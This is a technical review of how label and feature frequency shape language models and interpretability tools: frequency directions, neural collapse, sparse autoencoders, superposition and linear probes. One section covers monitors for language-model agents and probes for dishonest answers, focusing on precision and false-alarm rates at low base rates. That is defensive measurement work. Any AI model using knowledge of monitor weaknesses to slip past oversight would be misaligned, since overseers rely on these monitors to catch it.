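Language models such as GPT-2 learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This is a classification problem in which the text so far is the input and every token in the vocabulary is a class. Each token c has a classifier vector w_c, a row of the final weight matrix, called the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 has about 50,000 classes and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 (Wu and Papyan, 2024, *Linguistic Collapse*).

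These classes differ greatly in frequency. Chung and Kim (2025) found in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* that the 2,500 most frequent words make up about 75% of two large collections of web text and account for nearly 75% of a model's total loss.

Unlike the classes in most image datasets, tokens are partly a design choice. Chung and Kim trained the same kind of model with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. The smallest vocabulary already had a single token for almost every common word, so the larger ones mainly added rare classes. Going from the smallest to the largest lowered the average loss on the 2,500 most common words by about 0.1, but raised it on the 20,000 rarest from 11.2 to 13.4. The overall loss still fell slightly, because common words dominate it. One likely reason the loss on rare words rose is that a large vocabulary gives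 more of them their own class, with few examples, while a small one builds them from pieces that also occur in other words.

### Several correct answers, and contexts that never repeat

A text can continue in several ways, whereas a photograph of a truck has one correct label. Wu and Papyan give an example from TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. Over half of its sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The best prediction gives the comma a probability of 75%, so the loss can't reach zero however long the model trains.

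Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that long contexts almost never occur twice, so the training data contains only one continuation of each, even where others would have been just as good. In this respect, most of the data resembles image data with one label per image.

Most language models also make only a few passes through their data, whereas neural collapse emerges after many, and they have many more classes than features. The even arrangement of classes in neural collapse allows at most one more class than there are features, but the smallest GPT-2 has 768 features for 50,257 tokens, each of which is a class.

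### Where a model stores word frequency

An ideal classifier can adjust to label proportions by changing only its biases, but many language models have no biases in the final layer. They can get the same result by adding a fixed vector m to the features of every input. The score of each token c then includes the constant w_c · m, where w_c is the token's classifier vector, and this constant can stand in for the logarithm of the token's frequency. The features and classifier vectors of these models therefore have to encode label proportions that biases could otherwise have represented.

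According to *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), one bias vector in the block that produces BERT's and GPT-2's predictions appears to make common words more likely and rare words less likely.

Osier, in *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency / Rarity*, looked for a frequency direction in 20 models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters. The search used the models' weights, not their activations. For 18 of the models, Osier estimated token frequencies from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and then took these steps:

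1. Split the matrix of token vectors into its principal components, the independent directions along which the vectors vary.
2. Test each component separately for a relationship with log token frequency, and keep those that pass a strict significance threshold.
3. Predict log frequency from all the remaining components together, and use the regression weights to combine them into one direction.

A token's position along this direction typically correlated at about 0.9 with its log frequency. The direction appeared both in the unembedding matrix and in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as inputs. Overfitting can't explain a correlation this high in a model like GPT-2. A regression with 768 random components and 50,257 tokens would reach a correlation of only about √(768/50,257), or 0.12.

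Osier also trained two small models on Shakespeare, where the exact frequencies were known, and one of them had the highest correlation of all. This is weaker support than it seems, because these models predicted single characters, and with fewer than a hundred classes a regression can fit frequencies closely by chance.

The result shows that frequency can be read from the weights, but not that models use this direction. When Osier added multiples of it to the final activations of GPT-2 Small, the output shifted towards more common or rarer tokens, but only when the multiples were very large. The direction could also be a by-product of training, because nearly every example pushes the vectors of rare tokens away in a similar way. These vectors would then share a direction even if the model did not use it.

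Switching off parts of a model gives better evidence that it uses token frequency. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo and colleagues studied Pythia 410M, whose training data is public. They replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average and measured the change in loss. For some neurons, much of the change disappeared when they held the model's output scores fixed along the direction of log token frequency. These neurons therefore work partly by moving predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. The model's predictions were also closer to those frequencies when it was less certain, which is sensible when the context offers few clues.

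Word frequency can obscure other information in the activations. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used activations from three families of language model as summaries of whole texts, and found that these activations pointed towards common words unrelated to the content. The directions with the largest and smallest singular values in the unembedding matrix were responsible, so frequency involves more than one direction. Removing these directions improved results on a standard benchmark by up to 14.1% without retraining.

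### How often a fact must appear

Facts also vary in frequency, although they are not classes. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 kinds of factual relation, such as a country and its capital or a musician and their instrument. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear function could turn the model's representation of the subject, s, into its representation of the object, o:

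o ≈ W s + b

Here s comes from a middle layer and o from the last. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o. They then used the function to edit the representation of a subject, for example to change the model's output for the instrument Miles Davis plays from trumpet to guitar. They call the share of successful edits "causality" and treat a relation as almost perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9.

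To measure frequency, the researchers searched about 2 trillion tokens of training data for some 10,000 subjects and objects, and counted how often each subject-object pair appeared in the same training sequence. This gave them counts for two OLMo models at eight points during training. For a third model, GPT-J, they used counts from whole documents.

Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subject-object pairs appeared in the training data an average of at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, though three models are too few to be sure. Causality correlated more strongly with pair counts (0.82) than with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

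The thresholds held early and late in training, which suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share. OLMo-7B had seen 41 billion tokens at the first measurement and 2 trillion at the last, so a pair that had occurred 1,000 times had appeared once per 41 million tokens at the first and once per 2 billion at the last. If the training text is well mixed, a fact's share stays about the same throughout training and only its count grows.

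These thresholds apply to averages over a relation, so they don't give the number of times a model must see a particular fact. A model can also know facts from relations that fall below them. OLMo-7B, given five examples, correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the pairs occurred together only about 21 times on average and the causality score was 44%. The results don't establish that frequency causes linearity, because Merullo and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain the models with different counts. Common relations may also be more regular, for example, which could explain the linearity.

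The relationship is strong enough that frequency can be estimated from linearity. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on measures of linearity from OLMo-7B, then used it to estimate how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. Estimates of how often pairs occurred together were much less convincing.

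### The geometry of possible next words

The free-feature models of image classifiers have a counterpart for text. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, treats all occurrences of the same context as one example with a probability for each possible next token. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), Zhao, Behnia and colleagues extend this to features that training can choose freely. As the penalty on weights and features approaches zero, the matrix of scores takes the form

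scores ≈ L_in + R × L_mm

L_in stays finite and depends on how often each token follows each context. L_mm depends only on which tokens ever follow each context, and its multiplier R grows without limit.

For example, suppose that only "cat" or "dog" ever follows either of two contexts. "Cat" appears 90% of the time after the first context and 50% of the time after the second. The gap between the scores of "cat" and "dog" settles at log 9, or about 2.2, in the first context and at zero in the second, while both words' lead over the rest of the vocabulary keeps growing. This growth is the same in both contexts, so the contexts' features end up pointing in the same direction despite the different frequencies.

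Word frequency still affects this geometry through the number of distinct contexts a word follows. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) approximates L_mm by a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, minus the column's average, so repeating a context doesn't change the table. If every context has only one next token, this table is the centred label matrix from image classification, and a word that follows many contexts acts like a common class.

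The model should also learn the strongest patterns in the table first. In a small artificial language about living things, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next helped separate mammals from other animals.

The theory assumes that a model has at least as many features as tokens and is trained until its loss is as low as possible. One of the main tests used 128 features and a vocabulary of 104 tokens. Real models meet neither condition, so the exact geometry is unlikely to hold in them.

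Models with free features also leave out similarities between inputs. In *Structure Before Collapse*, transformers learned artificial languages in which each input had one correct label. Early in training, inputs that shared an attribute, such as red circles and red squares, had similar features even if their labels differed. After thousands of passes through the data, this grouping weakened and the features depended more on the labels. The early stage also appeared when some categories were much more common than others. This stage may be more relevant to real language models, which make few passes through their data, but the experiments did not test training on fresh text.

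### Most of the variance comes from context

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured how far real language models are from neural collapse, using 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Abrahao sorted the activations just before the last layer by the token that came next, then grouped the tokens into ten categories with similar average activations. The variance splits exactly into three parts:

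| Source of variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

Complete neural collapse would reduce the first row to zero. It stays high partly because the model uses the features to compute a probability for every token, not just the one that comes next. "Blue" can follow both "the sky is" and "she painted the door", but the other plausible next words differ, so the features must differ too. The shares weight each token by its count, so they describe common words better than rare ones.

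Abrahao also proves a minimum for the variance within a category of two tokens:

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

D is the variance of the features within the category, q is the average probability of the first token, and I measures how much information the context gives about which of the two tokens comes next. R is an upper bound on the distance between the two classifier vectors. The factor q(1 − q) appears again, so a choice between a common token and a very rare one requires little variance.

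Abrahao presents this minimum as the reason language models can't fully collapse. It does prevent a whole category from collapsing to a single point when the choice of token depends on context. But each token could still collapse to its own point, because those points can be far apart, so the minimum doesn't explain the large share of variance in the first row. The measurements fit this narrower reading. Categories in which context gives more information about the choice of token had more widely spread token averages in all 16 combinations of model and grouping that Abrahao tested, but they did not consistently have more total variance.

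In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 training steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of six model sizes it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, unlike in the artificial languages, where the early grouping faded.

### Weight decay and the size of a category

In free-feature models of image classifiers with more than two classes, common classes get longer classifier vectors. Abrahao argues that this does not extend to categories of tokens, because weight decay applies to each token separately. If w̄_k is the average classifier vector of category k, which contains n_k different tokens, the total penalty is proportional to

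Σ ‖w_c‖² = Σ n_k ‖w̄_k‖² + Σ ‖w_c − w̄_k‖²

The first and last sums run over tokens, and the middle one over categories. An average vector of a given length therefore adds 100 times as much to the penalty in a category of 1,000 tokens as in one of 10, however often those tokens occur. With two categories, the best lengths are exactly proportional to 1/n_k. In an example with three categories that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the text and have penalties in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, the lengths are 1.08, 1.42 and 1.89, so the most common category has the shortest vector.

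Abrahao tested the prediction in four models, with two samples of tokens and three ways of grouping them. Categories with more tokens had shorter average vectors in all 24 cases, even after controlling for how often the categories occur. With the number of tokens held fixed, frequency had no consistent effect.

Averaging alone could produce much of this pattern. The average of many vectors tends to be shorter than the average of a few, because their differences cancel. The length falls as n^(−0.5) for random vectors with no shared part, and more slowly for vectors with one. The measured exponents, between −0.03 and −0.36, are within this range and far from the −1 predicted for two categories. Comparing the categories with random groups of the same sizes would help separate the two explanations. Training models without weight decay, which Abrahao did not do, would help show whether the ordering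 depends on it.

### Which classifier results carry over

The slow learning of rare labels applies most directly to language models, because it depends on each label's share of the gradient, although the Adam optimizer reduces the effect. Language models also correct for label proportions, but those without output biases have to do so through their features.

Minority collapse may also occur in language models in its extreme form. In an image classifier, the vectors of classes with no training images became almost identical. Some vocabularies contain tokens that almost never occur in training, and similar pressure acts on their vectors. Osier's frequency direction ranked known "glitch tokens", such as SolidGoldMagikarp, among the rarest. This ranking is consistent with collapse but doesn't test whether the tokens' vectors have merged. The exact thresholds for minority collapse don't apply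 to language models, since most of the proofs require about as many features as classes.

The fully even arrangement can't occur either, for the same reason. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on TinyStories and found only a looser version of it. With larger models and longer training, the features for each token became less scattered, and the token averages spread more uniformly in all directions.

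Researchers need to measure the spread of the angles to detect such an arrangement, because the average angle is uninformative. Abrahao points out that subtracting the mean from K vectors makes them sum to zero. If the resulting vectors are equally long, the average cosine between them is always −1/(K − 1), even if the vectors are random.

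## What analyses of a trained network miss

A network can encode an attribute and rely on it for its answers even when a researcher's analysis misses it. Many layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, so researchers summarise them, and many summaries favour the directions in which the activations vary most. A rare attribute adds less to that variation than a common one that shifts the activations equally far, so these summaries are more likely to leave it out, however well the network has learned it.

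### Keeping only the largest components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two components and ignore the rest. An attribute present in 1% of X-rays would have to shift the activations about five times as far as one present in 50% to account for as much variance.

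Lampinen and colleagues showed that analyzing only the top components of a layer can miss part of what a network computes. They took a network that had learned an easy and a hard attribute perfectly, and kept only the top components of its last hidden layer. With two components, the network still identified the easy attribute perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy fell less on the hard attribute than on the easy one.

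A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters that matched the easy attribute, so a viewer could conclude that the network computes nothing else. Training networks on additional easy attributes pushed the hard attribute into even lower-ranked components. The t-SNE maps showed the hard attribute somewhat more clearly when there was only one easy attribute, but they also obscured it when there were several.

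Both attributes were present in half of the inputs, so these tests concern difficulty, and extending their results to rare attributes is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for PCA, because PCA depends only on variance, and rare attributes explained less variance in the prevalence experiment.

The simplified network's accuracy may not reveal the loss. If an attribute is present in 1% of inputs, a network that no longer represents it can always answer "absent" and be right 99% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues point to work by Friedman and colleagues, who reduced parts of a transformer to their top components. The simplified model was accurate on familiar data but failed on harder test sets, possibly because the discarded components held subtler features that only the harder cases required.

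### Comparing two networks

Representational similarity analysis tests whether two networks organise their inputs in the same way. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network, and correlates the two sets of distances.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of attributes. A network trained on both an easy and a hard attribute looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one, even though it computed the hard attribute too. Networks trained only on a hard attribute did not look particularly similar to each other, even when trained on exactly the same task.

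Rarity would probably reproduce only part of this pattern. Networks trained on the same hard task can look different because a hard attribute can be computed in several ways, each with its own pattern of distances. A rare but easy attribute allows less of this variation.

However, networks with different functions should look more alike when the attributes that distinguish them are rare. Suppose two networks both encode an attribute that is present in half of the inputs, and each also encodes a second attribute that the other ignores. Suppose too that each attribute shifts the representation by the same distance, that the shifts are at right angles, and that nothing else varies. If the second attributes are also present in half of the inputs, the squared distances between representations have a correlation of 0.5 across the two networks. If they are each present in 1%, the correlation is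 0.93, because about 98% of input pairs do not differ in a given rare attribute. Two networks that detect different rare diseases could therefore look almost identical.

*Representation biases* raises a similar possibility in neuroscience, where very different models match brain activity about equally well. If the simplest or most common features dominate every model's representation, comparing the models with brain activity may mostly measure features the models share.

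### Dictionaries of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations in order to split them into interpretable features. It converts each pattern of activations x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the pattern by multiplying each number by a direction of its own and adding up the results. The set of directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises

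‖x − x̂‖² + λS

where x̂ is the rebuilt pattern, S is a penalty for using many or large numbers, and λ sets its strength.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out which features a dictionary should learn. In the simplest case, each feature is either absent or present with a strength of 1, and its direction is at right angles to all the others. Without a direction for feature i, the loss is 1 whenever that feature is present. With one, the loss is only λ. If the feature is present in a share p_i of inputs, adding its direction reduces the average loss by

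p_i (1 − λ)

A dictionary with room for N directions does best by learning the N most frequent features and leaving out the rest, because a feature present in 1% of inputs counts 100 times as much as one present in 0.01%. The network's answers do not affect this weighting, so a rare feature gets no extra weight even if it decides an important answer.

Michaud and colleagues note that this prediction agrees with earlier observations. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that dictionaries for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet covered concepts roughly in order of frequency. The text used to train the dictionaries closely resembled the model's training data, so the finding could not show whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary text or in the model's training data mattered.

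Making a dictionary larger may add fewer rare features than this argument suggests. Some features vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and a dictionary can keep reducing its loss by assigning dozens of directions to different parts of the circle. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature behaved like this and all the others were simple. With 100 million directions, the dictionary found only 3 million features. It is unresolved whether real dictionaries behave this way. In their experiments, extra directions soon stopped reducing the loss when the points also varied in distance from the centre.

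### Testing dictionaries on known features

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so researchers also test dictionaries on artificial activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built these activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four types of dictionary they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but one type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

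With these frequencies, the rarest 57% of the features account for only about 1.4% of all feature occurrences, so a dictionary can miss all of them with almost no drop in explained variance.

Each dictionary had 3,200 directions, one for every feature, so lack of room did not cause the failures. Slow learning is a more likely cause, since a rare feature also contributes little to the gradient. But unequal frequencies do not explain all the failures. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. The clearest evidence that unequal frequencies hurt recovery is therefore TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43%.

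In practice, dictionaries probably also have too few directions for all the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a larger artificial test with 16,384 features. They recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 directions because real dictionaries are always smaller than the number of features in a language model. The type of dictionary that best matched the true features was relatively poor at reconstructing the activations. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, assumes that dictionaries of 4,096 directions learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, and uses the other 12,288 as examples of what a dictionary should not contain.

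There is less evidence about particular rare concepts in real networks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches dictionary features to labelled attributes of bird photographs. None of the four images retrieved for purple underparts, a rare attribute, showed it. The paper takes this as a sign that matching depends on a concept's frequency. One failure is weak evidence for that, and a rare attribute also has few labelled images to use in finding the right match.

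### Missing from the dictionary or from the network?

If no dictionary feature responds to purple underparts, the dictionary may have missed the attribute, or the network may not encode it. Research on superposition addresses the second possibility. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so features interfere when several are active at once.

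*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the small compression model that Liu and colleagues later adapted. In an example with five features and two dimensions, the model represents the two most important features in a dimension each and drops the other three. As all the features become active less often, the model can represent four of them, and eventually all five.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, used the same kind of model with 10,000 features and explained the outcome by comparing two costs. Leaving out a rare feature causes an error roughly proportional to its frequency, however many dimensions the model has. Including the feature causes interference, which shrinks as dimensions are added. For equally common features, the number of dimensions at which the model starts to represent them all grows roughly as

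E log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. When frequencies differ, the model adds features in order, from the most frequent to the rarest, and needs more dimensions to represent them all. These results cover only moderate inequality. In one of the main settings, the most common feature was only about six times as frequent as the rarest.

Even when every feature has a direction, its frequency affects how the model represents it. Guo and colleagues found that more frequent features took up more of the space and suffered less interference, yet had shorter vectors. By their analysis, the model filters interference from rare features with a stricter threshold, and a rare feature needs a longer vector to pass it. Liu and colleagues found that rarer features had shorter vectors in their version of the model, so the relationship between frequency and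 vector length varies even among models this simple.

The order in which a model drops features can also change. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, compressed five equally important features into two dimensions and found that the model dropped the most frequent ones. Readers suggested two explanations. A feature that is active in most inputs interferes with the others more often, so including it causes more error. And if a feature is almost always active, the model can use the bias to predict it every time. Neither explanation applies to features that are active in a small share of inputs, so the result is compatible with the model dropping the rarest features first when all of them are rare.

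Some evidence suggests that language models do represent rare features. Liu and colleagues found that four families of open language models behave like the version of their own model in which all features are represented but overlap. If the language models also represent all features, a feature missing from a dictionary is more likely to have been missed by the dictionary than to be absent from the network. This evidence is indirect because the language models' true features are unknown.

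### Looking for a rare attribute on purpose

A linear probe can find an attribute that accounts for very little variance, because it learns from labels for that attribute and does not have to reconstruct the rest of the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that such probes outperform sparse autoencoders. Interventions also work on low-variance attributes, as they did on the hard attribute in the network Lampinen and colleagues tested.

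Both methods require someone to think of the attribute first. Sparse autoencoders do not, which is why *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them. But an attribute that is both rare and unsuspected is still easy to miss, because nobody trains a probe for it and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is likely to leave it out.

Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers often choose which features to test by intervention after seeing which ones stand out in the activations. Intervening can confirm that a prominent feature affects the output, but it can't rule out that a subtler feature also matters in some cases. Changing the prominent feature strongly enough may even override the subtler one and hide its effect.

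A probe, which is a new classifier trained on a network's activations, can also rely on the wrong attribute. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a label that could be predicted equally well from an easy attribute or a hard one. The classifiers relied on both equally when both were weak predictors, but increasingly favoured the easy one as both became more reliable. A probe for a rare attribute could similarly rely on a more strongly represented attribute that usually accompanies it.

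The hard attribute remained after the top components were removed, which suggests one way to search without a hypothesis. Researchers could remove the strongest directions, or everything a dictionary can reconstruct, and look for structure in what is left. Much of it would be noise, and a rare attribute would still be hard to distinguish from other weak signals.

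## Label proportions in the data used to probe a network

Researchers train and test a probe on data they choose, whose label proportions may differ greatly from those in the network's training data. Changing the proportions in the probe's data does not change the network, but it can change the probe's score, the direction the probe finds and the threshold above which it predicts that the attribute is present. A probe may therefore perform poorly on a rare attribute because of its data, even if the network encodes the attribute well.

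### Scores that change with the share of positives

If 2% of the test inputs have the attribute, a probe that always outputs "no" is 98% accurate. A probe that detects 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the negatives is far more useful, but it is only 94.9% accurate.

Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, can change even more. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, calculates it for any chosen share of positives p:

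precision = pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

Here S is the detection rate, also called recall, and F is the false-alarm rate. If S is 90% and F is 5%, precision is 95% when half of the inputs are positive and 15% when 1% are. In the second case, 10,000 inputs include 100 positives, and the probe flags 90 of them along with 495 negatives. F1, which combines precision with recall, falls from 0.92 in the first case to 0.26 in the second.

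The detection rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix, because each describes a single class. But a monitor can detect every positive by flagging everything, or avoid every false alarm by flagging nothing, so *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, which is 92.5% here whatever the mix. AUROC does not depend on the mix either. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing that precision-based measures change with the mix while those based on the ROC curve do not.

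These measures still need enough positives to be reliable. If a probe finds 18 of 20 positives, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 68% to 99%.

A monitor can also have a high AUROC but detect poorly at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring requires. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents that combined activations with observable information. With thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of positives, and one with 0.935 caught 72%. The shortfall is partly due to cautious thresholds. On 762 new requests, the second monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.1% and caught 71% of positives. Even at that rate, its precision would be about 26% if 1% of requests were positive.

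*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case with 100,000 interactions. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of benign interactions has a precision of 48% if 1% of interactions are attacks. If only 0.1% are attacks, precision drops to 8%, and the false-alarm rate must be ten times lower to bring it back up to 47%.

### How proportions affect the direction

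The simplest labelled probe uses the difference in means between positives and negatives as its direction. Each mean comes from one class, so the proportions do not bias the difference. They do affect how noisy it is. If each activation has variance σ² within a class, sampling error adds this much variance to each coordinate of the direction:

σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) = σ² / (n p(1 − p))

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives, and n is their total. For the same n, the error variance is 25 times as large with 1% positives as with 50% positives.

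The table gives approximate results on new inputs for a hypothetical example in which activations have 2,304 dimensions, as in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each dimension has independent noise with a variance of 1, and the attribute shifts the activations by a distance of 5. The ideal threshold is halfway between the true class means, and the training midpoint is halfway between the average scores of the two classes in the probe's training data.

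| Positives | Negatives | Angle from the true direction | Accuracy in each class, ideal threshold | Positives found, training midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 11° | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 44° | 96% | 56% |
| 100 | 100 | 54° | 93% | 93% |

With only 100 positives, extra negatives improve the direction, but a threshold at the training midpoint then misses almost half of the new positives. The direction partly fits noise in the 100 training positives, so these score much higher than new positives and the midpoint is too high. With 100 examples of each class, the direction overfits both classes equally and the errors in the midpoint cancel. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect should be smaller in practice, but it is still a good reason to set the threshold on separate data.

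Logistic regression overfits in a related way when a layer has many activations compared with the number of examples. It can then separate the training classes perfectly, and its boundary approaches the one with the widest margin. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, show that training pushes examples onto the edge of the margin if they would otherwise fall inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 dimensions and 15% positives, this happened to more than half of the positives. It doesn't happen to new examples, and those from the rare class lie closer to the boundary, so they end up on the wrong side more often.

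Lyu and colleagues also prove that requiring a wider margin for the rare class moves the boundary without changing its direction. With the best margin, the two classes have equal error rates, but these rates still rise as the rare class's share falls. This comparison holds the total number of examples fixed, so a smaller share also means fewer examples of the rare class.

With more data, the directions can depend on the proportions for another reason. According to *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), logistic regression agrees with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method, on balanced data if both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. Fisher's method divides out the average spread within the classes, weighting each class by its share of the data.

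Suppose an attribute shifts the means of two activations by the same amount. Their variances are 1 and 4 among negatives, and 4 and 1 among positives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, Fisher's method gives both activations the same weight. At 1% positives, it gives the first activation 3.9 times the weight of the second, because the average within-class variance comes almost entirely from the negatives.

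Mild label imbalance may have little effect. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) used probes to evaluate features from sparse autoencoders and set class weights to mimic positive shares of 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation used in the evaluation fell only slightly. But weighting does not reduce the number of examples, so this test leaves out the noise from having few positives.

Principal component analysis, which uses no labels, is the most sensitive of these methods. Suppose an attribute shifts the activations by a distance of 4, and the variance apart from this shift is 1 in every direction except one unrelated direction, where it is 3. With 50% positives, the total variance along the attribute's direction is 5, so that direction is the first component. With 1% positives, it is only 1.16, so the unrelated direction comes first. The order switches at about 15% positives.

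### What balancing the probe's data costs

Researchers often balance probe data to avoid these problems. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives for each of four concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness. They say this prevents imbalance from biasing the direction or the estimate of accuracy, but imbalance would not have biased the direction because they used differences in means. Equal numbers still give the least noise for a given total and stop the midpoint threshold from drifting towards the rarer class.

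Accuracy on balanced data can be misleading when a probe will be used where positives are rare. Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe for Gemma-2-2B had an accuracy of 90% at the layer they chose. If it were equally accurate in both classes and 1% of texts were toxic, only about 8% of the texts it flagged would be toxic. A balanced test set also contains too few negatives to measure very low false-positive rates. Palit and colleagues held out 1,000 negatives per concept, so a probe with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about one false positive.

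Balancing by discarding negatives also wastes information when positives are scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) compared balanced training with training on all available negatives. They used 1,750 negatives to detect spam and 340 to detect dishonest answers, and tested every probe on balanced data. The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best types of probe. Recall is measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

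| Task | Positives in training | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 |

Extra negatives helped AUROC mainly when positives were very scarce. They did not clearly help the email probes detect spam in text messages, which were not in the training data. On these messages, AUROC rose by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but recall fell by 3.1 points, and both fell with 50 to 150 positives. This may be because a probe learns more from the extra negatives about ordinary emails than about what distinguishes spam in general.

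Researchers can avoid most of the drawbacks of balancing by training on all the negatives, weighting the classes in the loss, and setting the threshold on separate data. Weights alone do not guarantee good precision, as Dong and Zhong's class-weighted probes of single-cell models illustrate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since the true rate is seldom known exactly.

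### Looking for truth without labels

Balancing is harder when researchers have no labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, looks for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. It needs no labels, so it might reveal what a model treats as true on questions that people can't answer.

CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Is 7 a prime number? Yes" and "Is 7 a prime number? No". The activations for the two statements differ because they end in different words and because only one statement is true. To remove the effect of the word, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and does the same for the "no" statements. It then trains a probe to minimise this loss, summed over the pairs:

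[P(yes) − (1 − P(no))]² + min{P(yes), P(no)}²

P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the probe assigns to each of the two statements being true. The first term is lowest when these probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from assigning 50% to both statements.

Every pair contains one true and one false statement, so true and false statements are always balanced, but the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" (q) may not be 50%. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the original experiments all used balanced questions, and that the subtraction removes part of the truth signal when q is not 50%.

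A small calculation shows how. Suppose a true statement has a value of +1 along the truth direction and a false one −1. The "yes" statements then have an average of 2q − 1 and the "no" statements an average of 1 − 2q. After CCS subtracts these averages, the "yes" value minus the "no" value is

- 4(1 − q) if the correct answer is "yes"
- −4q if the correct answer is "no"

A probe with the right direction outputs "yes" when the difference is positive. Each difference in the table includes added noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the variance that truth contributes to the differences, 16q(1 − q).

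| Share of "yes" answers (q) | Difference if "yes" is correct | Difference if "no" is correct | Accuracy | Variance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 98% | 4 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 83% | 2.56 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 69% | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 52% | 0.16 |
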